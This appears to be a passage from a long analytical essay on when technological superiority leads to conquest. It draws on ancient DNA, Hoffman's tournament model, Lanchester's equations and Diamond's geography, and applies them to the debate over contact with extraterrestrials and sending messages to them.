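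Mixing was more extensive elsewhere. *Migration and Interaction in a Contact Zone* examined mitochondrial DNA from over 900 Bantu speakers in Angola, Zambia, Namibia and Botswana, and found that most of the variation came from different degrees of mixing with local peoples. The BaTwa of Zambia also retain ancestry from earlier foragers, according to *BaTwa populations from Zambia retain ancestry of past hunter-gatherer groups*. A sample of only Bantu speakers will miss foragers' descendants who kept their own languages, so it may overstate how completely the farmers replaced the foragers.

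*Ancient genomes reveal complex patterns of population movement, interaction, and replacement* used DNA from 20 ancient Africans to show that forager populations which once formed a continuous range had shrunk. But foragers who lived beside water and stored food seem to have resisted mixing with incoming herders. As on the lower Rhine, a dependable supply of wild food may have given them less reason to join the newcomers and supported a larger population that could resist them.

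### Neanderthals

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans settling widely in Europe. Researchers dispute whether modern humans had better technology and whether they used it to drive Neanderthals out. If both were true, this would be the most extreme case of all. Neanderthals hunted large animals, controlled fire and made glue from birch bark, and in the Middle East the two groups made similar stone tools for long periods. Proposed causes of the extinction include competition for food, climate, disease, inbreeding in small populations, and absorption through interbreeding. Most people outside Africa have 1 to 2 per cent Neanderthal ancestry. Some of the first modern humans in Europe also died out without leaving descendants there, so modern humans had no reliable advantage at first. The case is weak evidence about the effect of technology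 until archaeologists agree on how large the gap was.

### Do larger states spread their languages?

Language maps let researchers compare many more societies. In *Political complexity predicts the spread of ethnolinguistic groups*, Currie and Mace (2009) asked what determines how large an area a language covers. They combined maps of languages in Africa, Asia and Europe with data on climate, terrain, how people got their food, and political organisation. They left out the Americas and Australia, so the result does not depend on the conquests that Hawking and Tyson cited.

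They measured political complexity by counting levels of authority above the local community. D-PLACE's *Jurisdictional hierarchy beyond local community* describes this scale, on which stateless societies score 1, chiefdoms 2 or 3, and large states 4 or 5. Their statistical model allowed for languages of the same family having similar ranges, which partly avoids counting related cases as separate ones. Political complexity was the best single predictor of a language's area. How people got their food also mattered, while the ruggedness of the terrain had only a weak effect.

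*Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* (Hamilton, Walker and colleagues, 2020) compared a larger set of 1,121 traditional societies around the world. The table gives geometric means, which are less distorted by a few huge societies than ordinary averages are.

| Score | Societies | Population | Area (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 5,200 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 351 | 26,000 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 187 | 177,000 | 6,000 |
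| 4 | 140 | 713,000 | 13,100 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,600,000 | 14,400 |

The area roughly doubles with each level on average, but nearly all the growth comes between levels 2 and 4. The ranges also overlap so much that, given the spread of the data, a randomly chosen level 4 society would cover more land than a level 1 society only about 74 per cent of the time.

Currie and Mace suggest that complex societies replaced or incorporated simpler ones and spread their languages that way. This is plausible, but their data show where languages ended up, and people can adopt a ruler's language without dying or moving. The causation could also be reversed, since it may be easier to build a state where many people already speak one language. Political complexity is also not the same as technology. The Bantu languages, however, spread over much of Africa mostly without large states, and Arabs and Turks carried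 their languages into lands with older and more elaborate governments.

### Military technology in the Seshat databank

In the 2013 paper *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Peter Turchin and his colleagues simulated competing societies on a map of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. In the model, chariots and cavalry spread outwards from the steppe and made wars more intense. Under that pressure, societies whose institutions held large populations together conquered those that fell apart. The model explained 65 per cent of the variation in where large states arose, compared with 16 per cent for a version without the spread of military technology.

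In this model, weapons matter mainly because they put pressure on every society within reach. This differs from one side arriving with weapons the other has never seen, so the model's success supports the idea that war builds large states more than it supports Tyson's rule.

The team then built Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies such as population, government, writing and weapons. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin and colleagues (2017) reported that a single scale captures about three-quarters of the variation in their measures of social complexity. According to Complexity Science Hub's *The Seshat Project Helps to Single Out Those Theories on Socio-Political Evolution*, a later analysis used more than a hundred variables for 373 societies between 9600 BC and AD 1900, and identified farming and military technology,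 especially cavalry and iron weapons, as the main drivers of growth in social complexity.

*Rise of the war machines* found that military technology advanced with world population, connections between regions, and the spread of iron-working and horse riding. The size and sophistication of individual states seem to have made little difference. A large state could not count on having the best weapons, because new ones also spread to its neighbours. This fits the Mongol and Manchu conquests of China better than it fits the idea that advanced societies keep a lasting military lead.

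Critics have found serious problems with Seshat's coding. In 2021 the team retracted a prominent paper on religion after other researchers showed that it had treated missing evidence of belief in moralising gods as evidence that the belief was absent. About 60 per cent of the values on that question were missing. Historians also complained that research assistants had coded societies without enough help from specialists. The retraction did not cover the work on weapons, but the same mistake would be easy to make there, since wood and leather rot and many early societies left no written accounts of their wars.

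*The two types of society* largely reproduced the earlier findings about complexity with a different statistical method. But it used Seshat's data, so it cannot correct errors in the coding, and other databanks would help with this. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which relied on Seshat.

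### What prehistory adds to the count

The expansions of Anatolian farmers, steppe herders and Bantu speakers were unrelated to the European empires, so they add perhaps three independent cases. Studying more skeletons from the same expansions does not increase that number. In the Anatolian and Bantu cases, the side with better food production came to supply most of the ancestry over large areas, but the steppe case is harder to classify.

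The timescale also differs from that of the famous conquests. Cortés took Tenochtitlan about two years after he landed, whereas foragers and farmers lived near each other around the lower Rhine for well over a thousand years. A visitor after five centuries might reasonably have concluded that the two ways of life could coexist indefinitely. Even where one way of life eventually disappeared, its people often left descendants who joined the newcomers' communities or took newcomers into their own, so "disappearance" is a misleading word for many of these outcomes. Such mixing could still involve great suffering, because captives and slaves also had descendants.

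Ancient DNA has its own bias towards successful newcomers, because geneticists can detect a migration only if the migrants left descendants or bodies that someone has found. As far as anyone knows, the Norse in Vinland left neither. We know that they came and gave up only because of the sagas and the ruins at L'Anse aux Meadows.

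## Theories of when technological superiority leads to conquest

The Norse in Vinland and the Spaniards in Mexico both had iron weapons and ocean-going ships, unlike the people they met, but only the Spaniards conquered them. A useful theory has to explain this difference using facts that were knowable before the fighting began. Jared Diamond looked for an explanation in geography, and Philip Hoffman in the rivalry between European rulers. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, wrote equations for how troop numbers and weapons decide a battle. Another approach compares how fast newcomers can conquer with how fast the other side can copy them.

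### Geography and farming

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Diamond starts his explanation more than ten thousand years before Pizarro. Eurasia had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. Of the 14 large mammal species domesticated before the twentieth century, 13 came from Eurasia and North Africa, and only the ancestor of the llama and alpaca came from the Americas. Crops also spread more easily across Eurasia, because it stretches mainly from east to west and places at the same latitude have similar seasons. In the Americas, a crop moving north or south had to cross very different climates.

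Farming supported denser populations and fed people who did not farm, such as smiths, soldiers and officials. These populations formed states and developed better weapons. Crowded settlements and herds of animals also bred the diseases that later killed so many people in the Americas.

Diamond tested part of this chain on the Chatham Islands. The Māori and the Moriori descended from the same Polynesian farmers, but the islands were too cold for tropical crops, so the Moriori there lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. Their population stayed small, and they had no specialist soldiers. Geography can therefore change a society a great deal in a few centuries. It explains less about the Māori invasion, since the invaders' muskets came from Europe and the Moriori chose not to fight.

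Diamond's theory also fits the comparison of countries by Ertan and his co-authors, which found that Europeans were less likely to colonise places with a long history of farming. But the theory does not explain why the conquerors came from Europe in particular. Hoffman (2015) points out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that Chinese, Japanese or Middle Eastern invaders would have brought the same diseases to the Americas and survived them. The Portuguese had no advantage in germs, crops or livestock when they reached India.

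Diamond argues that Europe's lasting division into competing states led them to keep improving their weapons. Hoffman objects that eighteenth-century India was also divided and constantly at war. Its rulers adopted new weapons quickly, but most of the innovations came from Europe. Hoffman also doubts that smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. If it didn't, Pizarro lacked one of the advantages that writers often credit him with.

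Diamond's theory is strongest in explaining how large technology gaps arose between continents. It is less useful for explaining when a gap leads to conquest, because geography changes too slowly to explain why Tlaxcala fought Cortés in September 1519 and joined him in October. It also doesn't explain why people who can conquer others decide to do so.

### Hoffman's tournament

Hoffman explains Europe's lead in gunpowder weapons with a model from his earlier *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012). In the model, two rulers decide whether to fight for a prize worth P, such as territory, trade or glory. A ruler who enters the contest pays a fixed cost b to set up an army or navy and a tax system. He then chooses how many units of military resources, z, to raise.

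Each unit costs him c, which is a political cost, such as the risk that taxpayers revolt. Ruler 1 has the lower cost, or at least no higher, so c₁ ≤ c₂. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total resources, so ruler 1 expects to gain:

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

He keeps adding resources until one more unit costs as much as it adds to his expected winnings. The two rulers reach that point when:

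Pz₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁ and Pz₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂

Adding these equations shows that total resources equal P/(c₁ + c₂). Dividing one by the other shows that z₁/z₂ = c₂/c₁, so ruler 2 wins with probability c₁/(c₁ + c₂). Putting these results into his expected gain leaves:

P × [c₁/(c₁ + c₂)]² − b

Ruler 2 will fight only if this is at least zero. Ruler 1 always expects to gain at least as much, so both fight only if:

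P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

If the two rulers' costs are equal, the prize must be worth at least four times the fixed cost. This minimum rises to nine times the fixed cost if ruler 2's costs are twice as high as ruler 1's, and to sixteen times if they are three times as high. The book also puts a limit, L, on the resources each ruler can raise, and the formula applies when neither ruler reaches it.

When the prize is worth more than b but less than this threshold, ruler 2 stays out and ruler 1 takes the prize unopposed. Hoffman counts this outcome as peace, though people who gave up their land because resistance looked hopeless might not call it that.

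In the model, rulers improve their military technology by learning from fighting. Hoffman compares military spending to drawing straws of different lengths, where the longest straw is the best new weapon or method. If possible improvements are spread evenly between 0 and a, and the two rulers together spend Z units, the best improvement they can expect is aZ/(Z + 1). One unit of spending yields half of the maximum improvement on average, and nine units yield 90 per cent.

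The next pair of rulers starts with the improved technology. If the improvement is x, each unit of resources now does the work of 1 + x units, as when the bayonet let one infantryman replace a musketeer and a pikeman. Gains shrink as an old technology, such as mounted archery, approaches the limit, a. Gunpowder was newer and had more room for improvement, and advances in knowledge raised the limit.

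In Hoffman's model, gunpowder technology keeps improving only if rulers fight often, spend heavily on war, rely heavily on gunpowder rather than older weapons, and face few obstacles to copying advances. Western Europe met all four conditions. Hoffman reports that its principal powers were at war 71 per cent of the time between 1550 and 1600. In the 1780s France spent more than 7 per cent of its national income on war, and Britain 12 per cent. Rulers enjoyed the glory while their subjects bore most of the burden, and no major western European monarch lost his throne between 1498 and 1789 because of defeat in a foreign war.

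China had fewer rivals of its own size and also had to fight steppe nomads, against whom early guns were of little use. The Ottomans could not raise as much tax as their main European opponents. India had plenty of wars, but its rulers found it politically difficult to raise money for them.

The model can explain early conquests that industrialisation cannot. Europeans already controlled about a third of the world's land in 1800. Hoffman notes that the Industrial Revolution had scarcely begun in Britain by then and had not reached the rest of Europe. The model also helps explain why invaders found local allies. Hoffman argues that the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because they could not take Tenochtitlan without him, so their decision is evidence that Spanish technology mattered. Any invader could try to exploit local divisions, but a small force could attract allies only if it looked likely to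 win.

J. C. Sharman would object that the Europeans who went overseas rarely fought as European armies did at home. Hoffman avoids this objection partly by defining gunpowder technology very broadly, to cover swords, pikes, forts, training and administration. The definition has to include "everything that made victory more likely", so it is hard to imagine a victory without better technology among its causes. But Hoffman also has evidence that does not depend on who won. From the sixteenth century, Europeans exported guns to the rest of the world, and rulers across Asia hired European experts to make them.

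The model also gives both sides the same prize, whereas people defending their homes usually have more to lose than the invaders have to gain. This weakness matters more for first contacts. If the sides value the outcome at P₁ and P₂, the same steps give z₁/z₂ = (P₁/c₁)/(P₂/c₂). Defenders whose costs are four times the invaders' would have an even chance of winning if they valued the outcome four times as much.

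### Lanchester's equations

A ruler's spending tells us little about how a few well-armed people might defeat thousands. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), Lanchester tried to work out how much numbers matter in battle. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives his equations for a Red army with R fighters and a Green army with G fighters. Each Red fighter has effectiveness r, and each Green fighter has effectiveness g. If both sides aim at individual opponents, their losses over time are:

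dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

If they fire without aiming, losses also depend on how many people are there to be hit:

dR/dt = −gRG and dG/dt = −rRG

Lanchester's square law says that with aimed fire, the difference rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger term therefore still has fighters when the other has none, so an army's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of their number. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more people. Watkins gives Lanchester's example of a machine gunner as effective as sixteen riflemen. Dividing by sixteen suggests that 63 such gunners could replace 1,000 riflemen, but the law requires 250, because the number of fighters falls only by the square root of sixteen, which is four.

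With unaimed fire, rR − gG stays constant, so an army's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers. According to *Lanchester combat models*, Lanchester thought this linear law also applied to fighting with swords and spears. In a hand-to-hand fight, most of a large army is too far from the enemy to strike anyone.

Now take 168 Spaniards against 6,000 of Atahualpa's followers at Cajamarca. For the two sides to be equally strong, each Spaniard would have to be this many times as effective as each opponent:

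- Linear law: 6,000/168, or about 36 times.
- Square law: (6,000/168)², or about 1,280 times.

They would need slightly more to win, because at exact equality each side wears the other down to nothing (*Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts*, 2008).

The linear law fits better here, because most of the killing was with swords and lances. It implies that each Spaniard had to disable 36 people, on average, before anyone disabled him. Industrial weapons made much higher ratios possible. At Omdurman, the British and Egyptian army killed more than 200 opponents for each soldier it lost. But steel and horses alone would hardly have given the Spaniards a 36-to-1 advantage against soldiers who were armed and ready.

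Both figures assume that people fight to the last, but most armies flee long before that. Suppose Atahualpa's side would have fled after losing a tenth of its people, while the Spaniards, with nowhere to go, would have fought to the death. The Spaniards would have needed to be only 3.6 times as effective under the linear law (600/168), but still about 240 times as effective under the square law. A side that can frighten its opponents, as horsemen frightened people who had never seen a horse, may therefore need a much smaller advantage in killing power.

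The equations leave out surprise, which mattered most at Cajamarca. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes the basic model as a battle between two isolated forces that get no reinforcements. For one side to keep a steady advantage, effectiveness has to stay constant, and surprise changes it. When the Spaniards charged, the people in the square had few weapons and could hardly fight back, so their effectiveness was close to zero. Under the equations, a force of any size can defeat opponents with zero effectiveness.

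Lanchester's model also doesn't cover capturing the ruler, because armies in the model win by killing or disabling each other. Pizarro won by capturing Atahualpa and using his authority. Tens of thousands of Atahualpa's soldiers outside the town never joined the fight, so their numbers gave him no advantage. This method works only where everyone obeys one person, which is why nobody could use it against the Mapuche.

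Lanchester's equations are more useful for explaining why guerrillas are hard to beat. The damage from unaimed fire is inversely proportional to the area its targets occupy, so fighters who spread out over twice the area suffer half the damage. If they stay hidden while their enemy marches in the open, they can aim at an enemy who can't aim back. Better guns then give the stronger side less of an advantage than on a battlefield, at least until it finds a way to locate its targets.

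### The race between conquest and adoption

A side that survives the first battles can begin to copy, buy or steal its enemy's technology, so domination is more likely when conquest takes less time than adopting that technology. The Mexica had about two years before they lost their capital, while the Mapuche had seven years between the battle at Quilacura and their victory at Tucapel, long enough to learn how to fight men on horseback.

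Hoffman includes copying in his model as a number f between 0 and 1. When f is 1, each ruler learns as much from his opponent's spending as from his own, and when it is 0, he learns nothing from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one side spends nine units and the other spends one. The formula for learning gives these results, as shares of the possible improvement:

| Ease of copying (f) | Side spending 9 units | Side spending 1 unit |
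|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 85% |
| 1 | 91% | 91% |

In this example, copying half as well as possible closes most of the gap. But copying is often hard. Hoffman writes that distance was the main obstacle in the early modern period, because it was expensive to bring in weapons and experts. Craftsmen knew much that was not written in books, so a ruler might have to hire a whole team. Even then, a gunsmith could do little for people who had no iron. This helps explain why Japan, which already had skilled smiths, could make its own guns soon after seeing them, while the Taíno could not.

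The stronger side also keeps improving. Suppose newcomers begin with eight times the military effectiveness of a local society, which then doubles its effectiveness every ten years. If the newcomers do not improve, the local society catches up after three doublings, or 30 years. If the newcomers double their effectiveness every 15 years, catching up takes 90 years. A society can learn quickly and still be conquered, as many were in the late nineteenth century.

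The weaker side does not always need to catch up, though. It may avoid conquest by making it not worth the effort, as the Mapuche did for Spain. Adopting weapons may also fail to prevent conquest. Indian rulers had good guns, but the East India Company could raise more money and call on the Royal Navy. The race to catch up therefore predicts outcomes well only if it includes acquiring the means to pay for weapons and supply an army, which are usually much harder to copy than muskets.

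### When conquest pays

Newcomers who would win such a race may still prefer not to enter it. They can trade, demand tribute, settle on the land or leave the other side alone. Conquest makes economic sense only if they expect to gain more from it, after paying to fight and govern, than from the best alternative.

Trade tends to be more attractive than conquest when local people control the supply of something valuable and would fight anyone who tried to seize it. The Makassar sailors wanted sea cucumbers, which they could collect in northern Australia without governing anyone. Tribute suits conquerors who find a large farming population already used to paying a ruler. Hoffman estimates that Spanish America in the 1570s had perhaps 8 to 10 million indigenous people and about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry. The Spaniards could live off indigenous labour and taxes without replacing the population.

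Settlers who want only land, as in Australia, have less reason to keep its inhabitants alive than conquerors who need labour. But needing labour does not guarantee decent treatment, as the case of the Taíno shows. Stronger societies are likely to neglect places that offer little gain or are expensive to reach.

Conquest can also enrich the people who decide on it while making their country poorer. Atahualpa's ransom was 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold. Hoffman calculates that Pizarro and his men gained more than they would have earned in 250 years as labourers in Spain. The British Empire made no profit between 1880 and 1912 and needed a subsidy, which in effect moved money from middle-class taxpayers to the upper classes. If a conquest costs taxpayers 100 and brings investors 60, investors whose share of the tax is only 10 still have a reason to support it.

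Rulers do not always conquer the territory they could. Matteo Ricci, an Italian Jesuit who spent nearly three decades in China around 1600, thought China could easily conquer its neighbours but that neither its emperors nor its officials wanted to. Hoffman takes Ricci's account seriously because Ricci admired this restraint and was not trying to encourage an invasion. But not all of China's rulers were so restrained. The Ming had occupied northern Vietnam for twenty years in the early fifteenth century, and the Qing later conquered large parts of Inner Asia.

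### Conditions that favour domination

The theories and the cases suggest six conditions that make domination more likely. Not every conquest needed all of them. The British conquered India without much better weapons, for example, and settlers in Australia did not need a divided opponent. Nobody has measured all six across a representative set of contacts, so we can't say how much each one adds.

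- A large gap: the newcomers are far ahead in the technology that matters in that terrain, including transport and supply.
- Slow adoption: the other side cannot make, buy or capture the new tools before it loses its government or most of its people.
- Cheap access: the newcomers can reach the place, stay healthy there and replace their losses.
- Something worth taking: land, labour, minerals or a strategic position is worth more than it costs to seize, at least to the people making the decision.
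- A divided opponent: local rivals are willing to supply soldiers, food and information, which matters most when the newcomers are few.
- Weak restraints: no rival power, home government, court or public opinion is both willing and able to stop them.

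## The argument applied to contact with extraterrestrials

Some of these conditions would be much harder to meet if the aliens had to travel from another star, and others might not matter if the aliens only sent a signal. For half a century before Hawking's television series, scientists had been using human history to predict how contact would go.

### The analogy before Hawking

*Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs* (Michael, 1960), a report the Brookings Institution wrote for NASA, discusses what might happen if humans discovered intelligent life elsewhere. It notes that anthropologists knew of many societies that had been sure of their place in the universe but fell apart when they had to deal with unfamiliar people and ideas. Societies that survived usually had to change their values and behaviour.

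The team recommended research on how the public reacted to past shocks, such as the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, and on whether leaders should ever withhold news of contact. They also thought the news might unite humanity, either through a sense of its "oneness" or through "the age-old assumption that any stranger is threatening", as quoted in the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info.

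Michael's team worried about the effect of unfamiliar ideas rather than the invasion Hawking feared. The historical evidence that ideas alone can destroy a society is weak, because most societies that fell apart after contact were also losing people to disease or land to settlers. Japan in the 1850s is a better test, because it learned that it was far behind the West without losing most of its people or its land. Japan reformed rather than collapsing, which fits the team's point about disruptive change better than their point about disintegration.

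On 16 November 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a short description of humans and the Earth towards M13, a cluster of some 300,000 stars. It is still the most powerful known interstellar message, according to Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50*. M13 is about 22,500 light years away, so any reply would arrive about 45,000 years after the message was sent, as Supercluster noted.

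Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that any creatures out there might be "malevolent or hungry", and asked the International Astronomical Union to condemn such messages. The Independent dates his protest to a few days after the transmission, but the New York Times reported it in November 1976. According to daviddarling.info, Frank Drake, who had helped compose the message, told Ryle that it was too late to worry. The American diplomat Michael Michaud took a middle position and called for a public discussion of the benefits and risks.

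Diamond compared aliens with human conquerors in the New York Times Magazine in December 1999. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, quote his complaint that astronomers expected aliens to sit down for "a friendly chat". He thought aliens might kill, infect, conquer or enslave humans, or stuff them for museums, as humans had done to unfamiliar peoples, chimpanzees and gorillas. He called astronomers who planned to send signals "naïve, even dangerous".

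Diamond also mentions apes, which partly avoids the objection that all the historical cases involve one species. Gorillas could not learn to make guns or negotiate a treaty, and humans might be equally helpless against aliens. But humans have set up reserves to protect gorillas, so this comparison does not settle how aliens would behave either.

### Should humans send messages?

In February 2015 a group that included SETI researchers and the SpaceX founder Elon Musk published a statement against METI, the practice of deliberately sending messages to extraterrestrials. They said nobody could know how aliens would react, and wanted a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone transmitted. Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, call this the most diplomatic version of the objection. John Gertz was much harsher, calling METI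 "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical". He argued that a modern army could destroy Napoleon's in minutes, although only two centuries separate them, and that aliens might be much further ahead of us than that.

*Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) summarises the three main replies from METI's defenders. They argue that Earth is already easy to detect, so a message adds no danger; that the chance of harm is too unknowable to guide a decision; and that METI has other benefits that outweigh a tiny risk. The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev also argued that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, none will ever hear anything.

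The second and third replies conflict, because someone who can't estimate a risk can't know that it is tiny. The first depends on how much a message changes:

added risk = (P(noticed with a message) − P(noticed anyway)) × P(harm, given noticed)

The risk added by sending a message depends on how likely aliens are to notice us anyway. If the chance of harm once they notice us is 10 per cent, a message that raises the chance of being noticed from 90 to 95 per cent adds half a percentage point of risk. One that raises it from 1 to 20 per cent adds 1.9 points. Our earliest radio broadcasts have travelled only about 100 light years, and a powerful deliberate beam is far easier to detect than those broadcasts. Aliens with good telescopes could detect oxygen in Earth's atmosphere from much further away, but oxygen is a sign of life, not of technology.

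If a message makes no difference to whether aliens notice us, it will usually do little good either. An exception would be if aliens already know about us but are waiting for an invitation, a possibility that James Deardorff raised in the 1980s.

Some critics would allow messages but want to control their content. Baum and his co-authors advise senders to begin with simple mathematics and leave out human biology, which a hostile listener could use to design a weapon. The Arecibo message had included the structure of DNA.

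Few rules govern contact with extraterrestrials. In 1989 the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics approved a declaration asking researchers to verify a signal, announce it openly, and send no reply before international consultation. The committee updated the declaration in 2010 and set up a group in 2022 to revise it again, but the declaration has no legal force. In May 2025 the European Space Agency beamed Johann Strauss's *Blue Danube* waltz towards the Voyager 1 probe, which is in interstellar space. The broadcast was a celebration for people on Earth, but it shows how easily an organisation with a large dish can send a signal into interstellar space.

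### The range of possible outcomes

Baum and colleagues thought earlier writers had jumped to whichever outcome they hoped for or feared, so they set out a much wider range of outcomes. They counted any effect of aliens on humanity as contact, even if humans only detected the aliens from a distance.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | Humans detect aliens and learn that they are not alone; aliens share knowledge; aliens attack and lose |
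| Neutral | Aliens hide, pass unnoticed or do not want to talk; humans find them uninteresting or a mild nuisance |
| Intentional harm | Selfish aliens eat, enslave or attack humans; unselfish aliens harm humans for some wider good |
| Unintentional harm | Aliens bring diseases, invasive species, runaway machines, harmful information or cultural collapse |

They described more harmful scenarios than beneficial ones, but warned that this does not make harm more likely. They did not estimate any probabilities.

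Humans have had radio for little more than a century, while many planets are far older than ours. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, cite an estimate that the median Earth-like planet is 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than Earth. If civilisations had first built radios at random times over the past two billion years, only one in 200,000 would have done so in the last 10,000 years. Most of those that survived would therefore be far older than ours. They might not be equally far ahead, because technology may have limits, but Baum and colleagues think humans would almost certainly lose a fight with any aliens who could reach us.

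"Selfish" aliens are those that value only their own lives, welfare or other interests. Such aliens probably would not need humans for food or labour, since a species that can cross interstellar space should be able to make food and build machines. They might still want to spread a religion, remove a possible rival, or keep humans for entertainment, as humans keep sea lions.

Unselfish aliens could be dangerous too. Baum and colleagues imagine a species that values all civilisations equally and sees humans spreading rapidly and damaging their own planet. Such a species might destroy humanity to protect others, and would have reason to do so early, before humans spread to other planets. Baum and colleagues therefore suggest cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which aliens could detect in Earth's atmosphere, though they acknowledge there are better reasons to do so.

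Disease was the main killer in the Americas, but it may be the part of that history least likely to recur. Smallpox could pass from Spaniards to the Taíno because both were human. Alien germs would have evolved in different bodies and might be unable to infect anything on Earth. If they could infect us, we might have no defence against them, and a disease that attacked only crops could still cause famine.

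Baum and colleagues also warn that humans might lose confidence in their own culture. They write that contact between modern and Stone Age societies "usually leads to the demise of the more primitive society". They offer no count of cases, so their claim restates Tyson's rule without adding independent support for it.

### Would an old civilisation be peaceful?

The astronomer Jill Tarter, who co-founded the SETI Institute, disagrees with Hawking about extraterrestrials' motives. In an interview that Wright and Oman-Reagan quote, she said it made no sense to her that a civilisation could survive far longer than ours has and still be aggressive. She thinks surviving that long requires a species to limit its population and cooperate on global problems.

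This is a good reason to expect old civilisations to avoid destroying themselves, but a species can cooperate at home and still attack outsiders. Great Britain had no civil war while it was conquering India and Australia. Spreading to other planets may also weaken the pressure Tarter describes, since a species living on several planets could survive a war that destroyed one of them.

Wright and Oman-Reagan criticise both sides for relying on popular versions of human history. Pessimists assume that aliens would repeat European colonialism, and optimists assume that civilisations become more moral as they age.

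### Does expansion limit itself?

Tyson argued that aggressive settlers would end up fighting one another. Sebastian von Hoerner made a more precise argument about growth in 1975, which Haqq-Misra and Baum developed in 2009. Scholars use it to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens although they have had plenty of time to spread. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a ship could cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in ten million years, a tiny fraction of the Galaxy's age.

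The difficulty is that a population can grow exponentially, while the space it can reach grows only with the cube of time. Suppose a civilisation has filled its home system and grows by 1 per cent a year. Let its ships travel at the speed of light, through space with as many stars as there are near the Sun, about 0.004 per cubic light year. After t years:

population = e^(0.01t) times the original

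stars within reach = 0.004 × (4/3)πt³

After 1,000 years, the civilisation could have about 17 million stars for a population 22,000 times the original. But if each star supported only as many people as the original population, the civilisation would outgrow the stars it could reach by about year 1,850. If its ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, this would happen by about year 960. Better technology might let more people live around each star, but that would only postpone the problem.

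Exponential growth therefore has to stop, but the civilisation may have spread a long way by then. In the slower example, it could have reached every star within 96 light years. It might also slow its growth and keep moving outwards. Baum and colleagues call a civilisation "maximally expansive" if it spreads as fast as it can sustain. They think such a civilisation would probably consume Earth's resources and destroy humans who got in the way.

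The description of StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries*, an episode of Tyson's podcast, adds that if any civilisation had colonised the whole Galaxy, we would already see the evidence. This is a reasonable but inconclusive argument against an old galactic empire. If colonists had taken over Earth a billion years ago, humans would probably never have evolved. We could only be asking the question on a planet they had missed or not yet reached.

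### Empires and city-states

Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astronomer, doubts that most advanced civilisations would want to expand. He and Bradbury argued that colonial expansion has been "an exception, rather than the rule" in human history. They count no more than two dozen imperial powers, from Assyria to the United States, compared with countless city-states in Greece, Italy, Mexico and elsewhere.

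Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, describes two models of an advanced civilisation. An "empire-state" keeps spreading to gain more resources, while a "city-state" stays compact and uses what it has more efficiently. He expects advanced civilisations to consist of machines or uploaded minds, without the biological drives to have children and fill new territory. They would care mainly about processing information, which becomes less efficient when they are spread across light years and have to wait for messages.

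Physics may also give them a reason to avoid warm, crowded regions. The most information a conventional computer can process with energy E at temperature T is

I = E/(kT ln 2)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature doubles the amount of computing per unit of energy. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expect advanced civilisations to move towards the cold outskirts of the Galaxy. They might even prefer to leave younger civilisations alone, in case these discovered something new. In *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Ćirković connects the city-state model with Haqq-Misra and Baum's argument about growth, since both predict small, efficient civilisations.

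The historical part of the argument is weak. Counting states doesn't show how much territory the few empires took. Europeans alone controlled most of the world's land by 1914. City-states could also be aggressive. Athens forced other Greek cities to pay tribute, and Venice held colonies around the eastern Mediterranean.

Even if most civilisations never leave their home star systems, the ones we meet may not be typical. Suppose 99 civilisations each occupy one system and a single expanding civilisation occupies 10,000. Although only 1 per cent of civilisations expand, the expanding one holds 99 per cent of the occupied systems.

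Machines would not necessarily escape natural selection either. If some copied themselves and spread more than others, they would come to outnumber the rest, whatever goals most of the machines originally had.

### Plunder and the cost of distance

Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 125 million kilowatt-hours. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy alone would cost $12.5 million, far more than a kilogram of gold is worth. Stopping would normally take more energy. Metals and water are also common in space, so it is hard to imagine any bulk cargo worth carrying home from Earth.

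Slow ships would need much less energy, and settlers like Hawking's nomads would not have to send anything home. However, they could probably find the same materials on lifeless worlds. Ćirković quotes the astronomer Martin Beech, who argued that a civilisation able to re-engineer its own star could explore "by choice rather than by necessitated practicality". Such a civilisation would be less likely to invade out of need, but it might still do so out of curiosity, religion or fear.

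### Contact by signal

Most SETI researchers expect to find a signal or some other trace of technology, not a visitor. The historian of science Steven Dick thinks the European conquest of the Americas is a poor comparison for such contact, and prefers to compare it to the changes in thinking that followed Copernicus and Darwin. Another comparison is medieval Europeans' recovery of ancient Greek learning through Arabic translations, which carried no risk of conquest by the Greeks who wrote the books because they were long dead.

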